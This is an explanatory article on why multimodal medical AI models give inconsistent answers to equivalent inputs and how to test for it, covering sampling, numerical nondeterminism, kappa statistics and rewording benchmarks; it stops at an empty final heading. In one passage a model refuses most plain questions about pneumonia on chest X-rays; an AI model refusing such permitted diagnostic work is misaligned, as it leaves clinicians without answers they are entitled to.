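# Inconsistent answers from multimodal AI models in medicine, and how to test for and guard against them

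## What counts as an inconsistent answer

A multimodal model is inconsistent when it gives different answers to two inputs that mean the same thing clinically. Multimodal models, also called vision-language models, are generative AI models that take images as well as text and answer in text. In medicine, developers build them to draft radiology reports, answer questions about scans and tissue slides, and interpret images together with the rest of a patient's record. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that few had reached routine care by mid-2026.

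Hayden Field's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (The Verge, 2025) describes how Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, got inconsistent answers from MedGemma, an open medical model that Google released in May 2025. Gichoya gave the model a rib X-ray, stated the patient's age and gender, and asked what it saw. MedGemma identified the problem correctly. When she submitted the same image with only the question "What do you see in the X-ray?", MedGemma answered that it showed "a normal adult chest." For another X-ray, which showed gas under the diaphragm, the model first answered correctly, then gave several invented diagnoses after a slight change of wording.

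These are two anecdotes about an old model, whose successor Google announced on 3 December 2026 in *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026). Field's article also gives only one answer for each wording, so the wording may have caused the difference, or MedGemma might have answered differently the second time even with the same wording. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how the model arrives at an answer.

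### From an X-ray to an answer

A multimodal model handles everything as tokens. A text token is a word or part of one, and an image token is a list of numbers that represents part of the picture. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) describes production systems in which an image encoder divides the picture into fixed patches and converts them into tokens. The first MedGemma scales every image to 896 by 896 pixels and encodes it as 256 tokens, according to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*. That is one token for about 3,100 pixels, the area of a square 56 pixels wide. The language part of the model can use evidence of a hairline fracture only if the scaling and encoding preserve it.

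Structured data means data held in fields, such as laboratory values, vital signs and diagnosis codes. MedGemma accepts only text and images, so software has to write these fields out as text. The same potassium result can reach the model as "K 5.9", "potassium: 5.9 mmol/L" or a row in a table, which are three different strings.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For every token that could come next it computes a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

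$$p_k = \frac{e^{r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

Here $r_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) uses this formula with $T = 1$ for multiple-choice questions about medical images, and includes only the letters of the answer options.

Suppose a model answering a question about a fracture assigns a logit of 2.0 to "yes" and 1.6 to "no". At temperature 1, it answers "yes" about 60% of the time and "no" about 40%. At temperature 0.5, it answers "yes" about 69% of the time. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest logit, so the answer is "yes" on every run.

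Suppose that a rewording lowers the margin of "yes" over "no" by half a point, from 0.4 to −0.1. At temperature 1, the chance of "yes" falls from 60% to about 48%, a change nobody would notice without many repeats. At temperature zero, the answer changes from "yes" to "no" every time. Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes the randomness of sampling, but small shifts in the logits can still reverse the answer. In *PSF-Med*, a benchmark of reworded chest X-ray questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran the models they hosted themselves at temperature zero, so random sampling cannot explain the reversals they found in those models. Field's article gives no temperature for Gichoya's test, so either random sampling or a shift in the logits could explain its result.

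When a model writes a free-text answer, each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. If two early tokens are almost equally likely, the choice between them can therefore determine the whole reading. For example, after "The X-ray shows a normal", the model is likely to continue with "adult chest" and unlikely to describe a damaged rib.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, changes the logits the model produces for a given input. MedGemma is a variant of Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 with additional medical training, and users can train it further. Google suggests adjusting only the language part, so that it interprets the image tokens better, or adjusting the image encoder too. Any of these variants may answer the same question differently, so a consistency result for one version is little evidence about the next. Google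 also warns in *medgemma 1.5 4b it*, the model card for a later version, that MedGemma may be more sensitive to the exact prompt than Gemma 3.

### Equivalent inputs

Equivalent inputs differ in wording, file or form but should lead a competent clinician to the same answer. An identical input, run again, is the limiting case. Researchers test four kinds of change:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
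| Nothing | The same X-ray and the same question, submitted five times |
| The wording | "Is there a pneumothorax?" becomes "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" |
| The image file | The same X-ray, saved with stronger compression |
| The form of the finding | A potassium result as a table row, as a sentence, or as a photograph of the printout |

*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) lists abbreviations, shorthand, formatting and patterns of negation among the ways clinical wording can vary without changing meaning.

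The word "should" makes the definition hard to apply, because somebody has to decide what a competent clinician would do. Sadanandan and Behzadan counted a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. They used one language model, GPT-5-mini, to apply this rule to each pair and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check a sample. The two models agreed on 458 of 500 pairs, so even under this strict rule about one pair in twelve was open to dispute.

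Gichoya's rib X-ray would probably fail that rule, because the detailed question supplied the patient's age and gender. Age matters for some films. For example, a shadow in the upper chest that is normal in an infant would worry a radiologist in an adult. Age should matter very little for a visible rib problem, so the two prompts are equivalent for that film but not for all films. A tester has to choose whether prompts must be equivalent for every film or only for the one being tested. The strict standard is safer for a large benchmark, where no one inspects each image. The looser one is closer to clinical practice, where colleagues type in varying amounts of background.

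Other pairs of questions differ in meaning even though they look equivalent. Sadanandan and Behzadan give the example of asking "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?" about an ambiguous opacity, a pale patch on the film. Radiologists conventionally call a rounded lung lesion a nodule if it is up to three centimetres across and a mass if it is larger, so for a two-centimetre lesion "no" and "yes" are both correct. The first question also asks whether something is present, while the second asks only whether it is possible, so a careful reader might well answer "no" and then "yes" about the same patch. A test that scored those answers as a contradiction would penalise a model for reading correctly.

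"Collapsed lung" is the everyday name for a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall, but radiologists also speak of collapse when part of a lung has lost its air without a pneumothorax. Two questions that use these terms may therefore differ in meaning. Any count of contradictory answers includes some pairs like this, where the test is at fault. Altered images can cause the same problem. If compression erases a faint fracture line, the finding has changed and the model should change its answer.

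### Consistency and accuracy

A consistent model need not be an accurate one. Take 100 yes-or-no questions, each put to a model in wording A and again in wording B. Four imaginary models might score as follows:

| | Mostly right | Often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers hold steady** | 90 right in both wordings, 10 wrong in both | 40 right in both wordings, 60 wrong in both |
| **Answers change** | 65 right in both, 15 right only in A, 15 right only in B, 5 wrong in both | 25 right in both, 25 right only in A, 25 right only in B, 25 wrong in both |

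The model at the lower left scores 80% with both wording A and wording B, even though 30 of its 100 answers depended on the wording. Anyone comparing only the scores would miss this.

Consistency tests are also useful when the correct answers are unavailable, because if a yes-or-no answer changes between equivalent questions, one of the two answers must be wrong. Thirty changes therefore guarantee at least 30 errors among the 200 answers, an average error rate of at least 15%. But consistent answers can still be wrong, as with the model at the upper right, which never changes an answer and is wrong on 60 questions out of 100.

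Real models come close to both awkward cases. In a study published in July 2026, Wasif and colleagues tested the consumer chat versions of four models, identified only by family name, on eye charts filled with the letter E turned in various directions. On charts where all 61 letters pointed the same way, Gemini in its Fast mode gave every letter the same direction in 96% of trials. Its accuracy over all the E charts was 43%, the lowest of the four models, and it got none right on the chart where every E pointed up. Screening for self-consistency alone would have passed this model, although consistency here means agreement among identical letters on a single chart, which is less demanding than giving the same answer on separate runs.

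In the opposite case, accuracy stays stable while individual answers change. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this in pathology, in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, when they put reworded multiple-choice questions about tissue slides to four systems, one of which received only the text. Accuracy did not measurably change for any system, but between 8% and 23% of individual answers changed. Zhang and colleagues call this instability disqualifying in the clinic. That is a strong word for a result from multiple-choice questions, but a patient whose answer changes does not benefit when another patient's answer changes in the opposite direction.

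*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives reason to doubt that more self-consistent models are usually safer. It compared language models, adjusting for their scores on medical exam questions, and found that the more self-consistent ones were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, self-consistency did not predict which medical concepts would cause trouble, so a hospital could not use it to identify risky topics.

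A consistent answer is also worthless if the model would have given it whatever the image showed. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that some of the models least affected by rewording often gave the same answer when the image was blanked out. The problem persists in newer models. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), nine models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still reported a lesion in 41% to 62% of images from which the researchers had removed it.

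### How far clinicians agree

Clinicians disagree with each other too, and sometimes with their own earlier readings, so perfect agreement is the wrong standard for a model. The usual measure is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction can be large. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, radiologists and other clinicians agreed on whether a chest X-ray was normal for 87.9% of 240 films, but kappa was only 0.59. Working backwards through the formula, chance would already have produced agreement on about 70%.

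How well radiologists agree on a chest X-ray depends heavily on the finding. In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected readings from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, with at least two readers for each of 22,712 chest X-rays. Kappa was 0.92 for pneumothorax, 0.70 for fracture and 0.30 for pneumonia. Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague label definitions; rarity mattered less, since fractures were rare in the set and readers still agreed on them fairly well. Radiologists seldom disagree about pneumothorax, so a model that gives inconsistent answers about it departs further from their practice than one that does so about pneumonia.

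It is fairer, though, to compare a model's agreement with itself to a clinician's agreement with their own earlier answers. In *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?* (Mansour, Chaltiel and colleagues, 2025), three thyroid specialists judged 69 lesions twice, six months apart, choosing among five answers each time. They repeated their own earlier answer for 64%, 94% and 83% of the lesions. Agreement among the three was lower, at 38% in the first round and 41% in the second. In *Ultrasound-based deep learning model as an assistant improves the diagnosis*, doctors reading ultrasound scans of ovarian tumours also agreed with themselves (kappa 0.75) more than with one another (kappa 0.61).

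These numbers can easily be misused to defend a model. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), twelve language models working from text alone received the same clinical facts told in different voices, and the kappa between a model's own answers averaged 0.57. The least consistent thyroid specialist scored lower, at 0.50, but under conditions that didn't apply to the models: Mansour and colleagues had chosen the 69 lesions because they were hard to call, and the specialist's two readings were half a year apart.

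## Running the same case several times

Before testing whether a rewording changes a model's answers, a tester has to run identical cases several times to measure how often the answers change anyway. Suppose a model gives different answers on 8% of X-rays when it receives the same image and question twice. If a rewording also changes 8% of its answers, the wording probably made no difference.

A model can answer the same input differently because of random token sampling, small numerical differences in the computation, or an unannounced change by the vendor. A hospital can turn off sampling in many systems, but it can remove the numerical differences only if it controls the server, and it may never notice the vendor's change.

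### Sampling, rounding and silent updates

At temperature 1, a model with a 60% chance of answering "yes" and a 40% chance of answering "no" will give different answers in 48% of pairs of runs, even when the system has no fault. The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a random-looking sequence. Fixing the seed repeats the same draws, but the probabilities themselves can still vary between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats that variation as a separate problem of hardware and serving software.

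That variation persists at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open text model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the next token, where 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

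This happens because computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every addition. For example, suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds to 1,000, adds 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A language model's logits come from very long sums, so their last digits depend on the order of addition.

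That is usually harmless, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one question on which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware setup, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. The logit of "know" went from about 0.12 above that of "have" to just below it. A change of that size probably wouldn't flip a fracture answer with a margin of 0.4, but it might flip one with a margin of 0.1.

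Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the way a graphics processor (GPU) schedules its many parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for running a language model, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time. The lab attributes the change to batch size instead. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many there are. The answer to a radiologist's question can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the lab substituted routines that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. This is strong evidence for its explanation, since removing the suspected cause removed the effect. LMSYS accepted the diagnosis the same month in *Towards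 Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and built the fix into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

Besides batch size, results can vary because servers cut long prompts into chunks, reuse stored calculations from earlier requests and compute several candidate tokens ahead. *Vosti* (2026) argues that exact repeatability has to hold across the whole system, because even stable arithmetic can give different results when the software supplies it with different inputs.

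Yuan and colleagues ran four small text models at temperature zero on 12 hardware setups to measure how much the outputs varied. One reasoning model's texts diverged on more than 90% of 500 maths problems with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but on only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Accuracy on those problems varied far less, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the setups under BF16. The standard deviation was nine points on a 30-question test, but a single question there is worth more than three points. Most of the divergence therefore changed the text without changing whether the final answer was right. They caution that models handling other kinds of input might behave differently.

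Some models score the same medical photograph differently from run to run, even at temperature zero. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026) gave three models photographs of ten wounds that trainee eye surgeons had stitched in pig tissue. Each model scored every photograph on eight items three times in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same score all three times for 100% of the photograph-item pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 for 91% and GPT-5.5 for 70%.

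Operators who run their own models can make their output exactly repeatable, but the models run more slowly. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the order-preserving routines and 42 after some tuning. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing exact repeatability cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this is why operators have mostly kept the feature for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster method, which controls the shape of each batch instead and delivers 15% to 324% more output than the order-preserving routines. A hospital running MedGemma on its own machines could use such a mode, but one that sends images to a vendor depends on what the vendor offers.

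Exact repeatability can also mislead. If two answers are almost equally likely, a deterministic server will return the same one every time, and the clinician will never see that the other was nearly as likely. It makes sense to measure the variation before switching on deterministic mode.

Vendor updates are harder to detect because a model's name may not refer to one fixed version. An alias such as "gpt-5.5" points to whichever version the vendor currently serves, while a dated snapshot name is meant to stay with one version. Mushtaq and colleagues used aliases, so nobody can now establish which versions they tested. Consumer chat pages show even less. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, could check only the model name on the screen. The version behind it, the vendor's hidden instructions,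 the temperature and the routing of requests could all have changed during the test. Even if the model stays the same, a different GPU or a new driver can alter the rounding in its calculations, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes.

The timing of repeats helps to separate the causes of inconsistency. Differences between answers given within the same hour come mostly from sampling and rounding, while differences between answers given weeks apart can also come from updates. If answers agree within each session but differ between sessions, the tester should suspect an update. Possible updates are also a reason to keep monitoring after approval.

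### Setting up the repeats

The number of repeats determines how much instability a test can find. Suppose a model gives its less common answer to a yes-or-no question with probability $q$ on each run. The chance that $k$ independent runs will include both answers is

$$1-(1-q)^k-q^k$$

which gives:

| Chance of the less common answer | 2 runs | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
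| 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 18% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 32% | 48% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 40% | 48% | 72% | 91% | 99% | over 99% |

Medical studies commonly run each case three times. If a model contradicts its usual answer in one run out of ten, three runs will miss the contradiction in nearly three cases out of four. No study has established the correct number of runs. Five seem reasonable for screening a large set of cases, and 20 for the smaller number in which a wrong answer would be dangerous.

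The more times a tester repeats a case, the less likely it is that all the answers will match. The share of cases with unanimous answers therefore falls as runs are added, even though the model is no less stable, and a share from two runs cannot be compared with one from six. The average agreement between pairs of runs avoids this problem because its expected value does not depend on the number of runs.

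Extra repeats also cannot replace extra cases. Mushtaq and colleagues collected 720 scores, but from only ten photographs by five trainees, so the researchers treated their findings as hypotheses.

Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, give a good example of record-keeping. They put 60 written ethical dilemmas to five models three times each, and published each model's identifier, version, platform, query dates and settings. Adapted for images, a record of each run should contain:

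- the full model name, with a dated snapshot if there is one, and whether the run went through a chat page or a programming interface;
- the date and time;
- the exact prompt, including any system instructions, and the exact image file, with any resizing before upload;
- the temperature, the seed, any limits on which tokens the software may draw, the maximum length of the answer and any setting for reasoning effort;
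- whether the model could use memory, search or other tools;
- the complete answer, including refusals and failed calls.

Every repeat needs a fresh session, since a model may copy its previous answer if that answer is still in the conversation. The tester also has to decide in advance how to handle refusals. Mitsuyama and colleagues allowed no retries and recorded a refusal as a non-response. They used only text and set the temperature to zero. The share of dilemmas with the same answer in all three runs was 85% for DeepSeek-R1, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for GPT-5 and 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused one dilemma all three times.

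### What to compare

For a yes-or-no question it is enough to compare the final answers. Free text needs more judgement, because two reports can share most of their words and send the patient to different places. Xiao and colleagues handled this by having respiratory physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. The physicians sorted each pair into one of four classes:

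- completely consistent: the same interpretation, urgency and main recommendation;
- substantially consistent: differences only in wording or secondary details, leading to the same action by the patient;
- meaningfully different: a change in urgency, treatment or medication advice that could alter what the patient does;
- contradictory: opposite interpretations or incompatible recommendations.

They applied this scheme to 150 questions written from a patient's point of view, a third of which described emergencies. They put each question to three models through the public chat pages, once between 1 and 5 July 2026 and again between 11 and 15 July. With the first two classes counted as consistent, ChatGPT-5.5 gave consistent answers to 94.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 89.3% and Grok 4.1 to 84.7%. Outright contradictions were rare, with one pair of answers for ChatGPT, three for Gemini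 and five for Grok.

The changes in urgency are more worrying. In two pairs for ChatGPT-5.5, five for Gemini and eight for Grok, the advice moved by at least two steps on a five-step scale of urgency, or switched between emergency care and routine or home care. A patient who asks once cannot know that a second attempt would have produced different advice. The two rounds started ten days apart, so the figures include the effects of any updates in between as well as random variation, and Xiao and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

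Physicians cannot read every pair in a large test, so researchers have looked for measures that a computer can calculate. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) bases its measures on two definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement between measurements under the same conditions. Reproducibility is agreement under different conditions that the tester specified beforehand. In this study, the same conditions meant the same case, model, prompt and settings. The different conditions were five prompts, each asking for a different style of diagnostic reasoning, such as intuitive or probabilistic.

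For both properties they measured the meaning of the answers and, separately, the internal stability of the process that generates them. To compare meanings, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $e_r$ is the list for run $r$ and there are $R$ runs, the semantic repeatability score is

$$S=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\cos(e_r,e_s)\right)$$

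The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The formula averages the cosine over all pairs of runs and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. To measure semantic reproducibility, Shyr and colleagues averaged the lists for each prompt and then compared the averages.

Internal stability concerns the probabilities behind each token. Its measure is entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens:

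$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ among the $k$ most likely tokens, and $k$ was 30. The internal repeatability score is $1-\bar H/\log_2 k$, where $\bar H$ is the average entropy over all positions and runs. This score is meant to capture differences in certainty that the final answer hides. For example, two runs can both name meningitis when the model gave it nearly all the probability in one run and spread the probability across several diagnoses in the other. The internal reproducibility score subtracts the differences in average entropy between prompts in the same way.

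Both kinds of score have weaknesses that matter in medicine. "There is a pneumothorax" and "there is no pneumothorax" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model may place them close together. The entropy score averages over the whole answer, so it can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. For example, a 300-token report might be certain of every token except the diagnosis, which is an even choice between two diseases. The diagnosis has an entropy of 1 bit, but the average over the report is 0.0033 bits, giving a score of 0.999 out of 1. Internal reproducibility can also miss a change in diagnosis. A model that is 90% sure of meningitis under one prompt and 90% sure of migraine under another has much the same entropy both times, so it scores almost perfectly.

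Shyr and colleagues applied the framework to 518 medical exam questions and 90 real cases of undiagnosed disease, all in text. They ran every combination of case, prompt and model 100 times at temperature 0.5, producing 912,000 answers. The models were ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and the very small Llama 3.2-1B, all now old. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with diagnostic accuracy. Llama had the highest semantic reproducibility, perhaps because a weak model writes similar generic text whatever the prompt. The scores are useful for tracking one model over time, but they cannot replace a direct comparison of the diagnosis and the urgency.

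### Agreement beyond chance

When the answers fall into categories, studies usually report both raw agreement and kappa, and the two can seem to contradict each other. Suppose a model reads the same 100 images twice. Each time it answers "present" for 95 images and "absent" for five, and only one image gets "absent" both times:

| | Second run: present | Second run: absent |
|---|---|---|
| **First run: present** | 91 | 4 |
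| **First run: absent** | 4 | 1 |

The answers match for 92 images, so raw agreement is 92%. But two runs that each answered "present" 95% of the time, without regard to the image, would match on $0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$ of images. Kappa is therefore

$$\kappa=\frac{0.92-0.905}{1-0.905}\approx0.16$$

If the model had split its answers evenly between "present" and "absent", chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Kappa was low here because the runs mostly disagreed on the rare answer. The first run called five images "absent", and the second run agreed on only one of them.

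This explains how ChatGPT's answers could have high agreement but low kappa in de Araujo, Cavassin and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones*. Pulp stones are calcified lumps inside a tooth that can obstruct root canal treatment. The researchers cut 64 images of back teeth from panoramic X-rays, and a specialist found stones in 33 of them. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the researchers asked the free chat versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about each image six times. On average, 90.9% of ChatGPT's six answers matched its most common answer for that image (mean majority agreement), but kappa was only 0.26.

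ChatGPT's published error rates imply that it reported a stone in only about 45 of its 384 answers. A program that ignored the images and reported stones at random, at the same overall rate, would have done almost as well on majority agreement:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| "Present" answers, out of 384 | about 45 | about 291 |
| Mean majority agreement | 90.9% | 77.9% |
| The same, for random answers | 88% | 77% |
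| Images with six identical answers | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| The same, for random answers | 47% | 19% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.11 |

De Araujo and colleagues' description of ChatGPT's answers as highly reproducible relies on the raw percentages and is too generous given the comparison with the random program. Based on the kappa, when one run reported a stone, another run on the same image would do so only about 35% of the time. ChatGPT rarely reported a stone, and about 38 of its 45 reports were correct, but a dentist who repeated the question would often not have got the same finding again. Gemini was even less consistent about location, and there was no image for which it named the same tooth in all six runs. The specialist re-read all the images two weeks later and made the same judgement every time.

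Some researchers dismiss a low kappa. *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, which used text reports, found that GPT-4's three runs agreed completely on 84.2% of structured reports, while kappa was −0.005. Nearly all the outputs fell into one category, and the study treats the raw percentage as the more meaningful figure. That is fair when the rare category hardly matters, as with a report that is slightly out of format. If the rare category is a pneumothorax, a kappa near zero means that the model's positive findings do not recur, and the raw percentage hides this. Testers can avoid choosing between the two figures by reporting how often each answer recurred.

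Kappa also becomes erratic in small groups of questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five language models on ophthalmology questions, and GPT-5 had a kappa of −0.11 for one prompt on eye pathology and tumours. That figure shows very little because it is based on only seven questions.

A high kappa can also hide inconsistent answers if it is calculated only from whether each answer was correct. Madfa, Alshammari and Anazi (2026), in *Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts*, calculated it this way after showing 120 dental images to three AI systems twice, two weeks apart, and reported kappas from 0.787 to 0.937. ChatGPT, running GPT-4-turbo, had the highest kappa, and its figures imply that only one image changed between correct and incorrect. It misdiagnosed eight images both times, and could have given a different wrong diagnosis for each in the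 second round without lowering its kappa. The images also came from published textbooks, which may have been in the models' training data.

### Exam questions and bedside decisions

The main part of the ophthalmology test concerns 300 multiple-choice questions in text alone, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues excluded every question with an image. Each model answered three times under each of two prompts:

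| Model | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.966 | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.904 | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.860 | 83.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.842 | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.668 | 69.1% |

For a question with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.668 would mean that two runs gave the same answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 97% for o3's kappa of 0.966. GPT-5 is newer than o3, so a later release from the same company is not necessarily more repeatable. The most accurate model was not the most consistent. Averaged over the models, kappa fell from 0.885 on the easiest questions to 0.801 on the hardest.

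The image tests differ too much from this one in task, model and settings to show whether models give the same answer more or less often when they have to interpret an image. None of these repeat tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The newest models tested are ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Many decisions on a hospital ward, unlike exam questions, have no single right answer. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania wrote four short cases, again text-only, on which doctors commonly disagree. In one, a 72-year-old woman at high risk of stroke has had a bleeding ulcer treated and wants to go home, and the doctor must decide whether to restart her blood thinner before she leaves. In March and April 2025, the researchers ran each case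 five times on each of six systems, using fresh sessions and default settings.

Landon and colleagues scored consistency as the share of the five runs that gave the most common recommendation. The lowest score was 0.60, a three-to-two split, which is the lowest possible with two options and five runs. Choosing at random between the two options would average 0.69. Of the 24 combinations of system and case, 12 were unanimous, six split four to one and six split three to two. For the woman with the ulcer, both o1 and Grok 3 advised against restarting the drug in three runs and in favour in two.

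Some variation is defensible here, since competent doctors would also disagree. But a clinician normally sees only one answer, and none of the systems flagged the case as a close call. The team, writing for Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, advised clinicians to ask again or consult more than one model. OpenEvidence, a system specialised in medical literature, gave the same answer every time on each of the four cases and had the most assertive tone. On questions without a settled answer, such consistency and assertiveness could give a doctor more confidence than the evidence supports.

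Disagreement between repeated answers can signal an error. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, three models judged the stage of gum disease from written case summaries in three separate sessions. Claude's majority answer was wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where its answers split two to one, and in 7 of the 92 where all three matched. Repeating the question cannot reveal those seven unanimous errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash made a similarly consistent error in the Pennsylvania test, where in all five runs it misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury and advised against discharging a man whose kidney readings had risen slightly.

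## Rewording the question

After measuring how often a model changes its answer to an identical input, the tester rewords the question and keeps the image the same.

PSF-Med, a chest X-ray benchmark by Sadanandan and Behzadan, is the most detailed test of this kind. It has 26,850 questions about 9,785 images, with 92,856 rewordings in total, or about 3.5 per question. Four in five questions ask whether a finding is present, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?"

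### Writing and checking the rewordings

The images come from three public collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Hanoi. GPT-4 wrote five or six rewordings of each question. A rewording could swap in a synonym, rearrange the sentence, change how the question handles negation, change its scope, or make it more or less specific. GPT-5-mini then removed any rewording that would not have the same answer as the original question for every possible X-ray.

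This rule matters most for negation. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" ask about the same finding, but a model that reads the film correctly should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the negation rewordings. The published breakdown lists 16,714 negation rewordings as kept, which is more than could have remained at that rejection rate, so the two figures probably describe different versions of the data.

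The 91.6% agreement between GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 is weaker support for these verdicts than it appears. If each model had accepted 90% of the pairs, they would have agreed on 82% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.53. Two language models may also make the same mistakes, and Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human review would strengthen the benchmark.

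On the Boston images, 6.7% of rewordings changed the answer of MedGemma-4B, the smaller of the first two MedGemma models. That is also less than the disputed 8.4% of pairs, so in the worst case faulty pairs could account for all of that model's changes. But they cannot explain why RadFM, an older open radiology model, changed its answer on 36.8% of the rewordings in the same collection.

Clinicians can check the rewordings instead. In *PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026), six board-certified pathologists drafted and reviewed alternative descriptions of each diagnosis, such as "invasive ductal carcinoma" and "infiltrating ductal carcinoma". The nine models in this test score how well a description matches a tissue slide rather than writing an answer. The description with the highest score becomes the diagnosis.

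Wording still made a large difference. On lymph-node slides with four possible stages, a model called CONCH was right 63% of the time with the standard descriptions, but only 32% on average with one drawn at random from nine approved alternatives. On colon polyps, another model, KEEP, went from 7% to 35%. Cheng and colleagues chose the most favourable way of combining image patches for each task, which may explain part of these gaps.

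### Answers that don't fit yes or no

To compare answers, a program has to sort them into "yes" and "no". Sadanandan and Behzadan's program looked for words such as "present" or "absent" and discarded the responses it could not classify, which made up between 3.2% and 8.7% of the total depending on the model. Most of these were hedged answers ("possibly"), refusals or responses that did not address the question.

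Discarding unclear answers hides some of the inconsistency. A clinician who gets "yes" to one wording and "cannot determine" to another has received two different answers, but the benchmark does not count this as a change. Rewordings that changed the framing also produced unclear answers more often than synonyms did (6.8% against 4.2%), so more of their results were discarded. When Sadanandan and Behzadan put the unclear answers back and treated them as unchanged, flip rates rose by 1% to 3%. Treating them all as changes would give the upper limit.

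Discarding "unsure" answers and refusals would remove most of the data for some models and wordings. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3, the general-purpose model behind MedGemma, on 100 chest X-rays. The model refused 84 times when asked "Does this image contain pneumonia?" but only once when the prompt offered "No Pneumonia" and "Pneumonia" as options A and B. It answered the direct question 16 times and was correct in 15 of them, so a tester who discarded refusals would conclude that this wording was the best. It is better to treat "unsure" and "refused" as answers in their own right and count a move to or from them as a change.

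### Counting the changes

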